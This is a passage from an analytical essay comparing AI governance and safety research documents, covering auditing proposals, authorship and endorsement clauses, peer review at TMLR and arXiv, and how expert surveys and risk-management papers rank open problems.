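Turning analysis into advice first takes a judgement about what matters. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for approval, of which 10 are dangerous. A test catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless models, so a regulator who relies on it will stop nine dangerous models and hold back about 50 harmless ones. Better research could improve the test or make these figures more precise, but it couldn't show whether stopping the nine justified holding back the 50. That depends on how much harm the nine would have done and how much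 people would have gained from the 50. Anderljung and colleagues worry about this burden, particularly for small companies, but they think the possible harm could justify it. They also cite polls in which 52% and 70% of Americans supported official approval of some AI systems before release, which helps to show what the public wants but not whether approval would work.

Advice also needs somebody with the power to follow it. Any developer could adopt the four minimum standards, but only a government could impose them on all developers, and it would need expert staff to check compliance. By contrast, any researcher with the right skills can work on an open problem, and if she gives up, someone else can continue.

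Finally, the measure has to work, and in AI, whether it does is often an open problem. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could burden safety research and worsen the problem the rules were meant to solve. When writers aren't sure that a measure works, they can recommend a trial or a study instead, as much of the 2020 report does. Such advice is easier to defend, but following it may change very little.

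### Third-party auditing as advice and as questions

In a third-party audit, an independent outsider checks whether an organisation's conduct matches the relevant principles, rules or norms. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* begins its case for such audits by noting that developers have good reasons to keep trade secrets, personal information and dangerous systems private, but that those reasons also give them an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An auditor could examine the private material and tell the public whether the developer's claims were accurate.

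Brundage and colleagues describe four possible kinds of auditor: an independent body with government powers to punish violations, government agencies auditing among themselves, private experts, and companies that audit themselves and publish some of the results. They also mention a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the level of safety an industry must reach and private organisations compete to provide the oversight.

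They recommended only that a task force look into these options, because nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI and it was unclear who would pay. Three years later, Anderljung and colleagues went further by making outside scrutiny one of their minimum standards, and they suggested that regulators could audit companies themselves or through third parties.

In 2024 Reuel and colleagues put several questions about auditing on their list. Here they are beside the corresponding passages from 2020.

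| Matter | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Reuel and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "A coalition of stakeholders should create a task force" | Nobody named |
| Trade secrets | Auditors "can be given privileged and secured access" | How can access "be reconciled with commercial and/or safety concerns"? (question 40) |
| Personal data | The same privileged access | How can access to data "preserve privacy while enabling meaningful auditing"? (question 30) |
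| Trust in the result | Results "might be made publicly available" | How can anyone verify that the audited version "is the same as is deployed"? (question 63) |
| Money | The costs "will need to be borne by someone" | No corresponding question among these |

The 2020 report left the treatment of trade secrets to the task force, and Reuel and colleagues break that problem into technical questions. An auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers may get misleading results. One who can examine the model's inner workings will learn more, but might also steal the model. There are many levels of access in between, and question 37 is which kinds of audit each one allows. Even a little extra access can reveal secrets. Researchers have worked out one of the internal dimensions of commercial language models from the scores the models give to possible next words, though how much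 of a threat this is in practice is unclear.

Question 63 concerns a weakness in publishing the results, which is that a company may change its model after the audit. Reuel and colleagues describe a possible remedy that uses trusted execution environments, the sealed parts of a processor that can issue signed statements of what they ran:

1. The developer loads the whole system, including any filters on its inputs and outputs, into a group of these environments.
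2. The auditor examines it there and obtains a certificate for that exact system, which goes into a public registry.
3. A customer who later uses the system can request a certificate with each answer and compare it with the one in the registry. If the developer has changed anything, the two won't match.

The method needs a lot of extra computing, so for now it would suit only a few critical systems. Developers may also update their models more often than anyone can audit them, in which case customers would constantly see certificates that don't match. Somebody would also have to design a simple warning, like the one a browser gives for an insecure website. And it isn't clear that the method would stop a dishonest auditor from copying the model. Question 62 is about another possibility, zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that its model met some requirement without disclosing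 how it built the model. So far, these also take too much computation for large models.

These questions are more precise than the 2020 advice, and a researcher could start on one immediately. But they leave out much of what the task force was supposed to settle. Even if researchers answered all of them, companies could still refuse to let auditors in, and auditors might still rely on income from the companies they audit. A task force that solved only those problems might set up a well-funded audit system in which nobody could tell whether the approved model was the one in use.

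Reuel and colleagues cite the 2020 report when discussing why verification is useful, but they cite other research on audits. The comparison shows how the treatment of auditing changed, but it does not show that the later group was answering the earlier one.

### The policy brief in the governance paper

Reuel and colleagues add a two-page policy brief to their list of questions, with four recommendations of its own:

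- Provide funding and resources for technical AI governance research through open calls and funding bodies.
- Policymakers should "collaborate closely with technical experts" to set feasible objectives and find ways to achieve them.
- Government bodies such as AI safety institutes, which some countries have set up to test advanced models, should do their own research on technical AI governance as well as running evaluations.
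- Future AI summits, and bodies such as the G7 and the United Nations advisory body on AI, should give the subject more attention.

Three of these recommendations would direct money, staff time or attention to the research itself. The second is partly an exception, because it concerns how governments make policy. It closely resembles the first recommendation Brundage and colleagues made in 2018, that policymakers should "collaborate closely with technical researchers". The similarity after six years suggests that policymakers were still not doing this enough, that almost any group of technical experts can agree to give this advice, or perhaps both.

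None of the four recommendations covers what a government should regulate. An official could follow all of them and still decide for or against licences, export controls or compulsory audits. This fits Reuel and colleagues' decision to take no position on governance proposals.

Even so, the brief has to meet the same requirements as other advice. It is clear enough who should act, except in the first recommendation, which doesn't specify who should provide the money. Its value judgement is that this research deserves more support. Public money and expert time are limited, so some of that support would probably come from other work, such as legal research on AI or the evaluations that the institutes already run. The brief doesn't compare the research with these alternatives or state how much money it needs.

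The claim that the measure would work is harder to assess. Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools in their list "hypothetical and speculative" and don't claim that researchers can build them. They still argue that progress on the problems could help produce more robust governance "on net". These statements are compatible, because a project that will probably fail can still be worth paying for. But this argument supports funding research in general and doesn't show which of the 101 questions are worth funding.

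The brief's best evidence concerns gaps. For example, governments were already planning to rely on evaluations, although existing ones lacked robustness and validity. That is a good reason to fund better evaluations, but a weaker one to fund chips that report on their own workloads, which Reuel and colleagues regard as largely unproven.

### Whether these are separate kinds of document

Some of the older reports contain much of the same kind of material as the 2024 papers. After its recommendations, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists 18 research topics in four priority areas. It presents 17 of them as questions, and these outnumber its recommendations. One question is how far formal verification, the mathematical method behind much of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, can prove the important properties of an AI system. The exception is red teaming, which Brundage and colleagues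 say developers should prioritize.

This may explain why institutions described *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* so differently. GovAI says on its page that the report "lays out a research agenda", while the University of Cambridge (2018) called it "a clarion call for governments and corporations worldwide". Two years later, in *Towards trustworthy AI*, the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced the report on verifiable claims in similar words, as "a clarion call for AI developers worldwide". That is a strong description of the second report, which makes ten recommendations, beginning with one to set up a task force.

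Readers can also use a recommendation report as a catalogue of options, without accepting any of its advice. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper about how to regulate frontier AI, cites Anderljung and colleagues for their overview of the requirements that regulators could place on developers.

Everything can be placed on one scale, according to how much the writers have already decided. Question 63 is at one end, followed by the policy brief's request for research funding, the task force on auditing, the trial of rewards for finding flaws, the minimum safety standards and, at the far end, a compulsory licence. The scale works fairly well for whole documents, since each has material from several points along it.

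A question and a piece of advice differ in kind, even though open-problems papers and recommendation reports differ only in how much of each they contain. A good answer to a question can be no. If researchers proved that nobody could reliably match an audited model with the one in use, they would have successfully answered question 63. The same result would count against a recommendation that governments rely on such audits.

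A subject also doesn't necessarily move from questions to advice as people learn more about it. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked, "Could security features be incorporated into AI-specific hardware", for example to restrict access or help with audits. In 2020 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended that industry and academia work together on such features. By 2024 the subject was back on a list of questions, but the questions were much narrower. Question 51 is whether trusted execution environments can reliably confirm the identity of a chip or the data it is processing.

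## Authorship, endorsement and peer review

The people who list open questions about AI often also give advice about it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, signed *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in 2020 and all three of the 2024 papers. Markus Anderljung of GovAI signed the 2020 report, led *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023 and then signed both open-problems papers. A signature on one of these documents therefore means little unless readers know what the signatory contributed and how much of the document they endorsed.

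### Who signed what

| | Foundational Challenges | Open Problems in Technical AI Governance | Towards Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 42 | 33 (31 in the first preprint) | 17 |
| Leads | 1 | 2, equal | 2, equal |
| Other roles given on the first page | 14 major contributors, 16 advisers, 11 unmarked | None | None |
| Endorsement clause on the first page | No | Yes, committing only the leads | No |
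| Journal | TMLR, September 2024 | TMLR, April 2025 | None named |

The three papers list 92 names in total, belonging to 86 people. Anderljung, Stephen Casper, Alan Chan and Lewis Hammond signed both open-problems papers, and Bengio signed all three papers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 16 other authors, none of whom appear on either list. The difference in subject is a more likely explanation than institutional distance, since Oxford, Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and the Montreal institute Mila all supplied authors to both that paper and *Foundational Challenges*. Anwar and colleagues deliberately left out AI systems whose safety can be proved, the subject that brought Dalrymple and his co-authors together.

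Bengio's authorship means something different in each of the three papers he signed. He was one of the 16 advisers on *Foundational Challenges* and one of the 31 authors who did not commit themselves to all of the governance paper. He is the third author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which brings together several research agendas, including his own.

In the June 2024 announcement by Anwar and colleagues, David Krueger gave the main credit for *Foundational Challenges* to Usman Anwar, his second-year doctoral student, who had conceived and led the project and done a large part of the research, writing and editing. The paper's typical intended reader was a first-year student, as Anwar had recently been.

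Anka Reuel of Stanford and Ben Bucknall, then at GovAI, led the governance paper. They contributed equally and put their own names in random order. Citations normally shorten a list of 33 authors to the first name, so Reuel and colleagues ask people to cite the paper under both leaders' names. Shortly before its release, according to a transcript, Bucknall described it to an audience as work he had done with Reuel and "a bunch of other people", some of them in the room.

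### What credit an adviser earns

The role marks in *Foundational Challenges* are more informative than a plain list of names, which might lead a reader to assume that Bengio, an adviser, wrote a good part of the paper. But Anwar and colleagues don't explain on the first page what an adviser did, and they don't show who wrote which challenge. With one lead and 14 major contributors for 18 challenges, most of them may have taken charge of one each, but the marks don't establish this.

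Under the widely used criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to its data or their interpretation, and must have drafted the text or revised it critically. An author must also approve the final version and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Contributors who don't meet all four conditions belong in the acknowledgements, and general supervision of a research group is not enough for authorship. Computer scientists don't have to follow rules written for medicine, but the criteria are useful here because the word "adviser" doesn't make clear which of these conditions a person met.

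Suppose one adviser persuaded Anwar to split a challenge in two, rewrote part of the result and approved the final text. She would qualify as an author if she was also willing to answer for the whole paper. An adviser who only read a draft and sent two pages of comments would not meet the first condition, however good the comments were.

The acknowledgements make it harder to tell how advising differed from the other help the paper received. Anwar and colleagues thank ten people for discussing the idea and the early outlines, and another 19 for feedback on the draft. Those thanked include Bucknall, as well as Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini, two of the four people behind the 2021 list. Carlini discussed the project when it was still an outline, which seems similar to advising. The 16 advisers may well have done much more than the people in the acknowledgements, but readers can't check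 this. With about 100 pages of main text, the paper had room for a paragraph stating who drafted, revised or commented on each challenge, which would have made the difference clear.

The distinction between contributors and advisers matters more for a list of open problems than for an experiment, because much of a list's authority comes from its authors. A reader can check an experiment by repeating it. Someone who wants to know whether the questions on economic disruption are the right ones will probably look for an economist among the authors, find Anton Korinek marked as a major contributor, and be somewhat reassured. An adviser's name is less reassuring, because readers can't tell which parts the adviser read.

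### Signing without agreeing to everything

Reuel and colleagues state in a first-page note that, because of the paper's scope, "inclusion as an author does not entail endorsement of all aspects of the paper", except for the two lead authors. Each of the other 31 authors may disagree with any part of it, and the note doesn't record whether any of them do.

A long paper with many authors needs a clause saying that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the paper makes 100 debatable claims, and each author has an independent 99% chance of accepting each one. The chance that a single author accepts all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that two authors both do is about 13%, and for 33 authors it is practically zero. This exaggerates the difficulty, because real authors can argue and rewrite until more of them are satisfied. Still, without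 the clause, the lead authors would have to negotiate every sentence or cut the ones that somebody disliked.

The clause creates a problem for readers, particularly those of the policy brief at the back of the paper. An official might think the request for more research funding comes from 33 experts, when only Reuel and Bucknall have committed themselves to it. A summary that Reuel and colleagues published through a co-author's institute makes this mistake easier by presenting the project as the joint effort of "over 30 leading experts in AI governance". That is a fair description of who took part, but it doesn't show the official which of them agreed with the request.

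The clause resembles those in earlier recommendation reports. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, with nearly 60 authors, has an almost identical one, which also makes an exception for the primary authors. The note in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which has 24 authors, makes no exceptions, so it doesn't commit even Anderljung, the first author, to every claim. It adds that the authors' organisations don't necessarily agree either. That is a broad disclaimer for a paper that recommends standards, and in some cases licences, for a whole industry, but it accurately reflects how such reports are written, with many people contributing to parts of a text that a few people assemble.

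*Foundational Challenges* has no such note on its first page. Its acknowledgements end with the conventional sentence "All errors and omissions are our own", which if anything implies shared responsibility. Krueger instead put a disclaimer in the forum post announcing the paper, warning that only he and Anwar had written the post and that it might not reflect the views of the others. They apparently thought their co-authors were more likely to object to something in the post than in the paper. This is plausible, because they discussed existential safety in the post and had mostly avoided speculative dangers in the paper.

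A disclaimer doesn't remove an author's responsibility for the text, at least at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which published both lists. In a passage of its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the use of chatbots in writing, the journal holds authors "fully responsible" for any content that carries their names. A disclaimer is compatible with this if responsibility means answering for errors and misconduct. An author can vouch for the accuracy of a citation on chip security without thinking that it deserves public money. But an author who neither wrote nor checked the passage on chips is in an awkward position if it contains an invented reference.

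### What signing a position paper suggests

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has no endorsement clause on its first page, and one would be out of place. In the abstract, Dalrymple and colleagues say they will argue that their approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Anyone who signed the paper presumably believes most or all of that.

The introduction gives further evidence that they agreed from the start. Dalrymple and colleagues name seven earlier research agendas as central examples of guaranteed safe AI. Between them, eight of the paper's 17 authors wrote or helped to write all seven, so about half the group had already published on the subject.

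The eight still had to accommodate one another, so they made the definition wide enough to include weak and strong versions of each component. This let each of them sign without giving up an earlier proposal. When Nora Ammann later answered the critics, she was careful to speak only for herself. Signing a position paper suggests agreement with its main thesis, but probably not with every paragraph.

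Signing a list of open problems reveals less about a researcher's views than signing an argument, as Bengio's case shows. In the same spring, he signed an argument that tests and other mainstream methods will not be enough, and *Foundational Challenges*, which includes dozens of questions about how to improve those methods. Someone can consistently expect a method to fall short and still want it improved, but a reader could not have guessed from *Foundational Challenges* which approach he favoured.

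### Whether lists attract broader groups

A list of questions seems likely to attract more people than a set of demands, since it is easier to agree that something is unknown than to agree on what to do. The 2024 papers fit this pattern, with 42 and 33 authors on the lists and 17 on the position paper.

The pattern doesn't hold once older documents are included. Six people wrote the 2016 list and four wrote the 2021 one, while the 2018 report on malicious uses had 26 authors. The largest group of all signed ten recommendations in 2020. An endorsement clause evidently makes it easier for many people to sign recommendations, as the question form does for a list of problems. The number of authors also depends on how many subjects a paper covers, since each needs someone who knows it, and on how hard the lead authors recruit. Finding out who refused to sign and why would be a better test, but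 title pages don't list those people.

The text of *Foundational Challenges* supports the claim more strongly. In the governance section, Anwar and colleagues discuss proposals to license AI developers, including one by their co-authors Anderljung and Korinek. They next cite critics who fear that licences would let large companies capture the regulator and would stifle open-source work. In question 205, they ask what the merits and demerits of mandatory licences are, which both supporters and opponents can endorse as a question. They also cite both sides on models that anyone can download. Some researchers think language models may soon be too dangerous to release this way, and others want governments to study the added risk before restricting anything. In question 199, Anwar and colleagues ask for a better understanding of the risks and benefits.

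In the discussion of limitations, they explain that they concentrated on challenges that are imminent and "relatively undisputed". This also made agreement easier, but an item that 42 people can readily accept is less likely to be new to an expert, and a danger that only a minority takes seriously may be missing for that reason alone.

The paper does contain opinions, however. It calls discouraging high-risk approaches to AI development crucial and says that standards companies set for themselves should become legally binding. These are effectively recommendations, and no endorsement clause covers them. So a list may need less agreement than a report, but it still needs some.

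In the same section, Anwar and colleagues regret that academics lack a consensus about AI's risks and remedies, which leaves them unable to "speak with one voice" to policymakers. A list of open problems partly remedies this by letting a large group state together what it doesn't know. A government about to rely on one of those unknowns has good reason to listen, though the list doesn't tell it what to do instead.

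Breadth can also mean variety in where the authors work. Anwar and colleagues contrast their diverse academic line-up with the safety agendas of leading AI companies, which in their view mostly promote each company's own research. They list 23 affiliations, nearly all of them universities and none a leading AI company. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors with 13 affiliations, including a British government funder, several non-profit groups and Elon Musk's company xAI. It drew on more kinds of employer than Anwar and colleagues did, with fewer than half as many people. But it lacks variety of opinion about its central claim, which a count of affiliations doesn't measure.

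### Peer review at TMLR

TMLR publishes papers throughout the year and reviews them on OpenReview, a public website. Its policy on surveys suits open-problems papers. It calls for surveys that draw new connections between pieces of work, highlight trends or suggest open problems. TMLR sets no upper limit on length, but it doesn't promise a quick decision on papers with more than 12 pages of main content.

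The first preprint of *Foundational Challenges* came out in April 2024, and TMLR (2024) announced on 3 September that the paper had received two certifications, labels the journal gives to some accepted papers. Oxford's research archive accordingly lists the work of Anwar and colleagues as peer reviewed. The governance paper's preprint appeared in July 2024, and TMLR (2025) announced the paper's certification the following April. In between, its author list grew from 31 to 33. The gaps between preprint and publication, about five and nine months, aren't exact measures of review time, because authors can submit a paper before or after they post it. TMLR aims to decide on short papers in roughly nine weeks.

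Both papers have a Survey Certification. This is an honour but not an extremely rare one, as the digest that announced the governance paper's certification also listed one for a two-author survey of neural networks for physics. *Foundational Challenges* also has an Expert Certification, but this appears to recognise an author's record as a reviewer for TMLR, so it shouldn't count as extra evidence of the paper's quality.

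TMLR assigns three reviewers to a paper and publishes their reviews once all three are in. Other people can comment under their own names, and the authors can revise the text as often as they need during a discussion of two to four weeks. OpenReview keeps the revisions, so anybody who doubts an entry in either list can compare versions and look for an objection, which most journals don't make possible.

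Three reviewers can't check a document like *Foundational Challenges* the way they would check an experiment. Reviewers get two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for a longer one. For a main text of 100 pages, that means reading 25 pages a week, about four times the pace for a 12-page paper. The subject matter ranges from the internal workings of neural networks to labour economics and international law, and no three reviewers will know all of it. Far more specialists had read the text before it reached the journal, counting its authors and the 29 people thanked for their comments. But most of those readers had helped write it, and an outsider might have been more critical.

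Peer review is also a better check on the background sections of these papers than on the open questions at the end of them. TMLR asks reviewers to concentrate on whether claims are technically correct and to put less weight on subjective editorial judgements. Reviewers can check that a cited experiment is reported correctly, or that nobody has already solved a supposedly open problem. It is harder for them to judge whether a question is important or whether a more important one is missing, which is what readers most want to know.

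In the governance paper, Reuel and colleagues put their policy brief and their account of how they consulted experts on the classification in appendices. TMLR lets each reviewer decide whether to read appendices. The reviewers may have read these in full, but the journal didn't require it, so the paper's advice to governments has a weaker claim to have passed peer review than its main text does.

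Anonymity is also hard to preserve. TMLR hides authors' names from reviewers until it accepts a paper and asks reviewers not to look for them, but it lets authors post preprints under their names. Many people qualified to review a large survey of language model safety would have seen a preprint with 42 authors, or would know some of them. Reviewers who learn the names by chance are supposed to tell the editor if they think it will affect their judgement, but most people cannot reliably tell whether a famous name has influenced them.

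Once TMLR has published a paper, the text is final except in unusual cases. This is a problem for a list of open questions, because somebody may answer one the following month. Reuel and colleagues have an online repository of their questions, which they can update without the editors' permission, though those updates would not be reviewed.

### A position paper without a journal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* seems never to have been peer reviewed. The preprint lists no journal or conference, only its authors as copyright holders. Two years later, it still circulates as a preprint.

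"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" has still drawn plenty of criticism. Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds publicly attacked it or its predecessor, and Ammann, Steve Omohundro and others replied at length. In some ways this was better than a review. The critics signed their names, nobody had a four-week deadline, and the argument directly addressed whether the approach could work, which TMLR's reviewers might have set aside as a matter of opinion. But no editor could require Dalrymple and colleagues to make changes, for instance by holding up publication until they reconciled their definition with their stricter standard for a strong guarantee. Ammann's concession on that point is in a separate post, which readers of the paper may never see.

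### arXiv's rule for reviews and position papers

All three papers first reached most of their readers through arXiv, where computer scientists commonly post preprints. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and of a suitable kind, but they don't peer review it. At the end of October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would no longer take review articles or position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Authors have to send proof of acceptance, and the lighter review at workshops doesn't count.

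According to arXiv, this was a change of practice, not policy. It had never officially accepted either kind of paper, but moderators had let good ones through at their discretion, which worked while there were few of them. Language models then made such papers quick to produce, and the section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. Moderators considered most of these little better than annotated bibliographies, with no real discussion of open research issues.

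An open-problems paper consists largely of that discussion, so the rule can't have been aimed mainly at papers like *Foundational Challenges*, but it may still apply to them. TMLR treats both *Foundational Challenges* and the governance paper as surveys, and a busy arXiv moderator could easily do the same. The governance paper has a slightly better case for exemption because it is in arXiv's section on computers and society, and arXiv has said that the rule doesn't affect research papers about the effects of technology on society. It is debatable whether a list of questions about audits and chips counts as such a paper. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has no case for exemption, because it describes itself as a position paper in its abstract.

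If the rule had been in force in 2024 and moderators had applied it strictly, *Foundational Challenges* would have appeared on arXiv about five months later than it did, and the governance paper about nine months later. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* might still not be there. Delays that long are a serious problem for a list of open problems in a fast-moving field, because a student who picks a topic from an old list may find that someone has already finished it.

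Researchers can avoid the delay by posting a paper on their own websites or on a forum, but fewer of their peers will find it there, and those who do may hesitate to cite it. Submitting to TMLR makes a paper public on OpenReview at once, but without the authors' names. Anonymity matters little for most research, but the names are a large part of the reason to read a compendium, and a group that has recruited 42 people will not want to hide their names for months. Some machine-learning conferences now have a track for position papers, but their limits of eight or nine pages would leave no room for a hundred questions.

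The burden will fall more heavily on junior researchers than on well-known ones. Bengio can publish an argument on a personal website and count on people to read it. A second-year doctoral student with a good idea for a list needs arXiv more, and will now have more reason to recruit a well-known adviser or choose a topic small enough for a quick review. Students looking for a research topic benefit somewhat, though, if arXiv no longer has hundreds of careless lists that make the careful ones hard to find.

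New journals could shorten the wait. *An alignment journal features and policies* proposes a venue that would pay its reviewers and have one of them write a short public assessment of each accepted paper, covering its strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. The organisers want to help funders and researchers in neighbouring fields recognise good work. Such assessments would be especially useful for a compendium. A newcomer could learn in a page which of the 18 challenges a knowledgeable outsider found convincing. At present, she has a certification for the whole document and the longer reviews on OpenReview.

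## Ranking problems and deciding who should solve them

The 2024 lists give little help to a student who trusts them but has to choose a question, or to a funder deciding which questions to pay for. Anwar and colleagues pose 214 questions and Reuel and colleagues pose 101, but neither group ranks its questions, estimates what answering them would cost, or assigns them to anyone.

### Why a list might have no order

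Ranking research questions requires agreement about which risks matter most. Someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic will rank tests for dangerous biological knowledge much higher than someone who mainly fears discrimination will, and no experiment can settle who is right. A group of 42 authors might never have finished its paper if it had tried to agree on an order.

Researchers also differ in their skills. A cryptographer who could make progress on zero-knowledge proofs shouldn't take up labour economics just because a question about jobs ranks higher. Her best choice depends on how much difference she can make on each problem, which a single ranking for everybody can't reflect.

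These are good reasons for a researcher, but they don't help a funder. Suppose a foundation split $10 million equally among all 315 questions. Each would get about $32,000, which usually wouldn't cover a doctoral student for a year in the United States. The foundation therefore has to choose, and without guidance it may fund whoever is best known. The lack of a ranking matters more in the governance paper, which is partly meant for funders, than in *Foundational Challenges*.

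### What 53 specialists considered promising

In *Expert Survey*, published through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) set out to provide a ranking. They noted that neither of the 2024 lists included one.

They took their initial research areas largely from *Foundational Challenges* and partly from the governance paper, then revised the list after consulting about 15 experts. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories. They deliberately excluded policy work and research on social factors, so the list omits much of the sociotechnical part of *Foundational Challenges*.

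Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, most of them authors of papers that they had used as examples of the areas. Only 53 took part, about one in ten. Each respondent chose categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas in them by agreeing or disagreeing with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
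- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance rating by its average tractability rating to get a "promise score", with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings for either importance or tractability and ranked the other 76.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
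|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 74 | Why models with more parameters than they seem to need still work well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
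| 75 | How training algorithms favour some solutions over others | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Practical tests ranked high and the theory of deep learning ranked low. This broad pattern is more reliable than the exact ranks, because many scores come from only three or four people. Only three respondents rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have ranked third, and a 3 would have put it sixth. The area that ranked sixth, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, had 16 ratings, so its rank is much more reliable.

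The 29 missing areas include all those in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Hardly any respondents rated these areas, but a funder who looks only at the ranking might conclude that specialists consider them unimportant.

Another problem is that O'Brien and colleagues asked people to judge the fields they knew. This makes sense, but people tend to think well of the field they chose, and nobody could check for this because the survey was anonymous. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of broad optimism, but the result would be the same if most researchers believed only in their own work.

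Respondents disagreed most about "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", an area that includes guaranteed safe AI. O'Brien and colleagues cite Dalrymple and colleagues as an example of work in it. Twelve people rated the area's importance, giving it an average of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63, which is very high on a five-point scale. Seven fives, two fours, a two and two ones would produce these figures. The area ranked 45th, but almost none of the respondents probably held the middling opinion that this rank implies.

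They agreed much more about evaluation methods, an area that ranked 14th and includes the trade-offs between safety and performance from *Foundational Challenges*. A cautious funder would prefer this area, while one willing to accept many failures for an occasional large success might choose the disputed area. An average score doesn't help with that decision, so the figures on disagreement may be as useful as the ranking.

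### How the scoring rule can reverse a ranking

The ranking can depend on the formula, as two invented projects show. Project A would protect AI models from theft and scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability. Project B would improve the warnings that chatbots give users and scores 3 for importance and 3.5 for tractability.

| Rule | Project A | Project B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance × tractability | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 3.5 = 10.5 | B |
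| Importance + tractability | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 | A |
| Importance² × tractability | 25 × 2 = 50 | 9 × 3.5 = 31.5 | A |

Multiplying makes sense if importance measures the benefit of a full solution and tractability measures how much of that solution the money would buy. But the respondents rated how strongly they agreed with a statement, and a person can agree just as strongly about a threat to 1,000 lives as about a threat to a million. Suppose Project A has a 5% chance of saving 10,000 lives and Project B has a 40% chance of saving 500. The expected benefit is 500 lives for A and 200 for B, although B has the higher promise score.

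Even the numbering of the answers can affect the ranking. In the real survey, research on how language models reason scored 17.50 and evaluation methods scored 17.40. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same responses would have produced scores of 10.00 and about 10.06, and the two areas would have changed places.

The budget in the definition of tractability also favours smaller projects. Controlling access to AI models and securing their interfaces against attack scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. This area might have ranked far higher if the definition had assumed $100 million over ten years. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly list such areas separately and recommend larger programmes for some of them.

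The formula has no term for harm the research might cause. One respondent worried that work in the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, would also help developers build more capable systems. A funder who shares this worry has to adjust the score by hand.

### Sorting problems by why they remain unsolved

A high score doesn't show that a problem needs more research, because sometimes the methods exist and nobody uses them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies problems by what is holding up a solution. The paper has 29 authors, including Stephen Casper.

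They started from the standards that other industries use to manage risk, which divide the work into planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. For each stage they reviewed the literature and compared what the standards require with what AI developers do. They identified 39 problems, assigned a type to all but one, and listed the actors best placed to work on each.

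| What is holding up a solution | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or strains it | 18 | How to base the acceptable level of risk on actual harm |
| People broadly agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all | 12 | How to keep outside assessors independent |
| Experts have not reached a consensus | 8 | How much access outside assessors need |

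Acceptable risk is the clearest case of a conflict. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. When a model can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help with a weapon, the developer adds safeguards or holds back its release. Reaching such a threshold shows that harm is possible but not how likely or severe it would be, so nobody can compare the threshold with the aviation or nuclear figures.

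Knowing a problem's type helps a funder decide what kind of effort to support. A study comparing different levels of access for outside assessors could help experts reach a consensus. The assessors' independence is a different type of problem. Developers often choose and pay the people who examine their models, and researchers have already proposed remedies, such as paying assessors from a common fund or having a regulator assign them in rotation. Funding more computer science research would do little to make assessors independent, because somebody has to persuade or compel developers to accept such remedies.

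Some of the labels are debatable. Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can let the total risk rise gradually without anyone noticing. If every model may be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, since 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. They classify this problem as poor implementation, which implies that people agree on the right approach, but from their own description it looks more like a lack of consensus.

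The assignments are less informative than they appear, because AI developers are among the named actors for 37 of the 39 problems, usually along with researchers, regulators or outside evaluators. The two exceptions are the independence of assessors, where leaving developers out makes sense, and the design of schemes for classifying AI systems. When four groups share a problem and none has the lead, each can reasonably wait for the others, and being named in a paper doesn't oblige anyone to act. Still, an assignment to "developers' evaluation and safety teams" gives readers a starting point that the 2024 lists don't provide.

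Ziosi and colleagues don't rank their problems either, and they warn against using the number of problems listed under a stage as a substitute for a ranking. A stage may have few entries because people don't understand it well enough to identify its problems. They also don't propose solutions, because they think the people directly involved are better placed to find them.

### Priorities agreed at a conference

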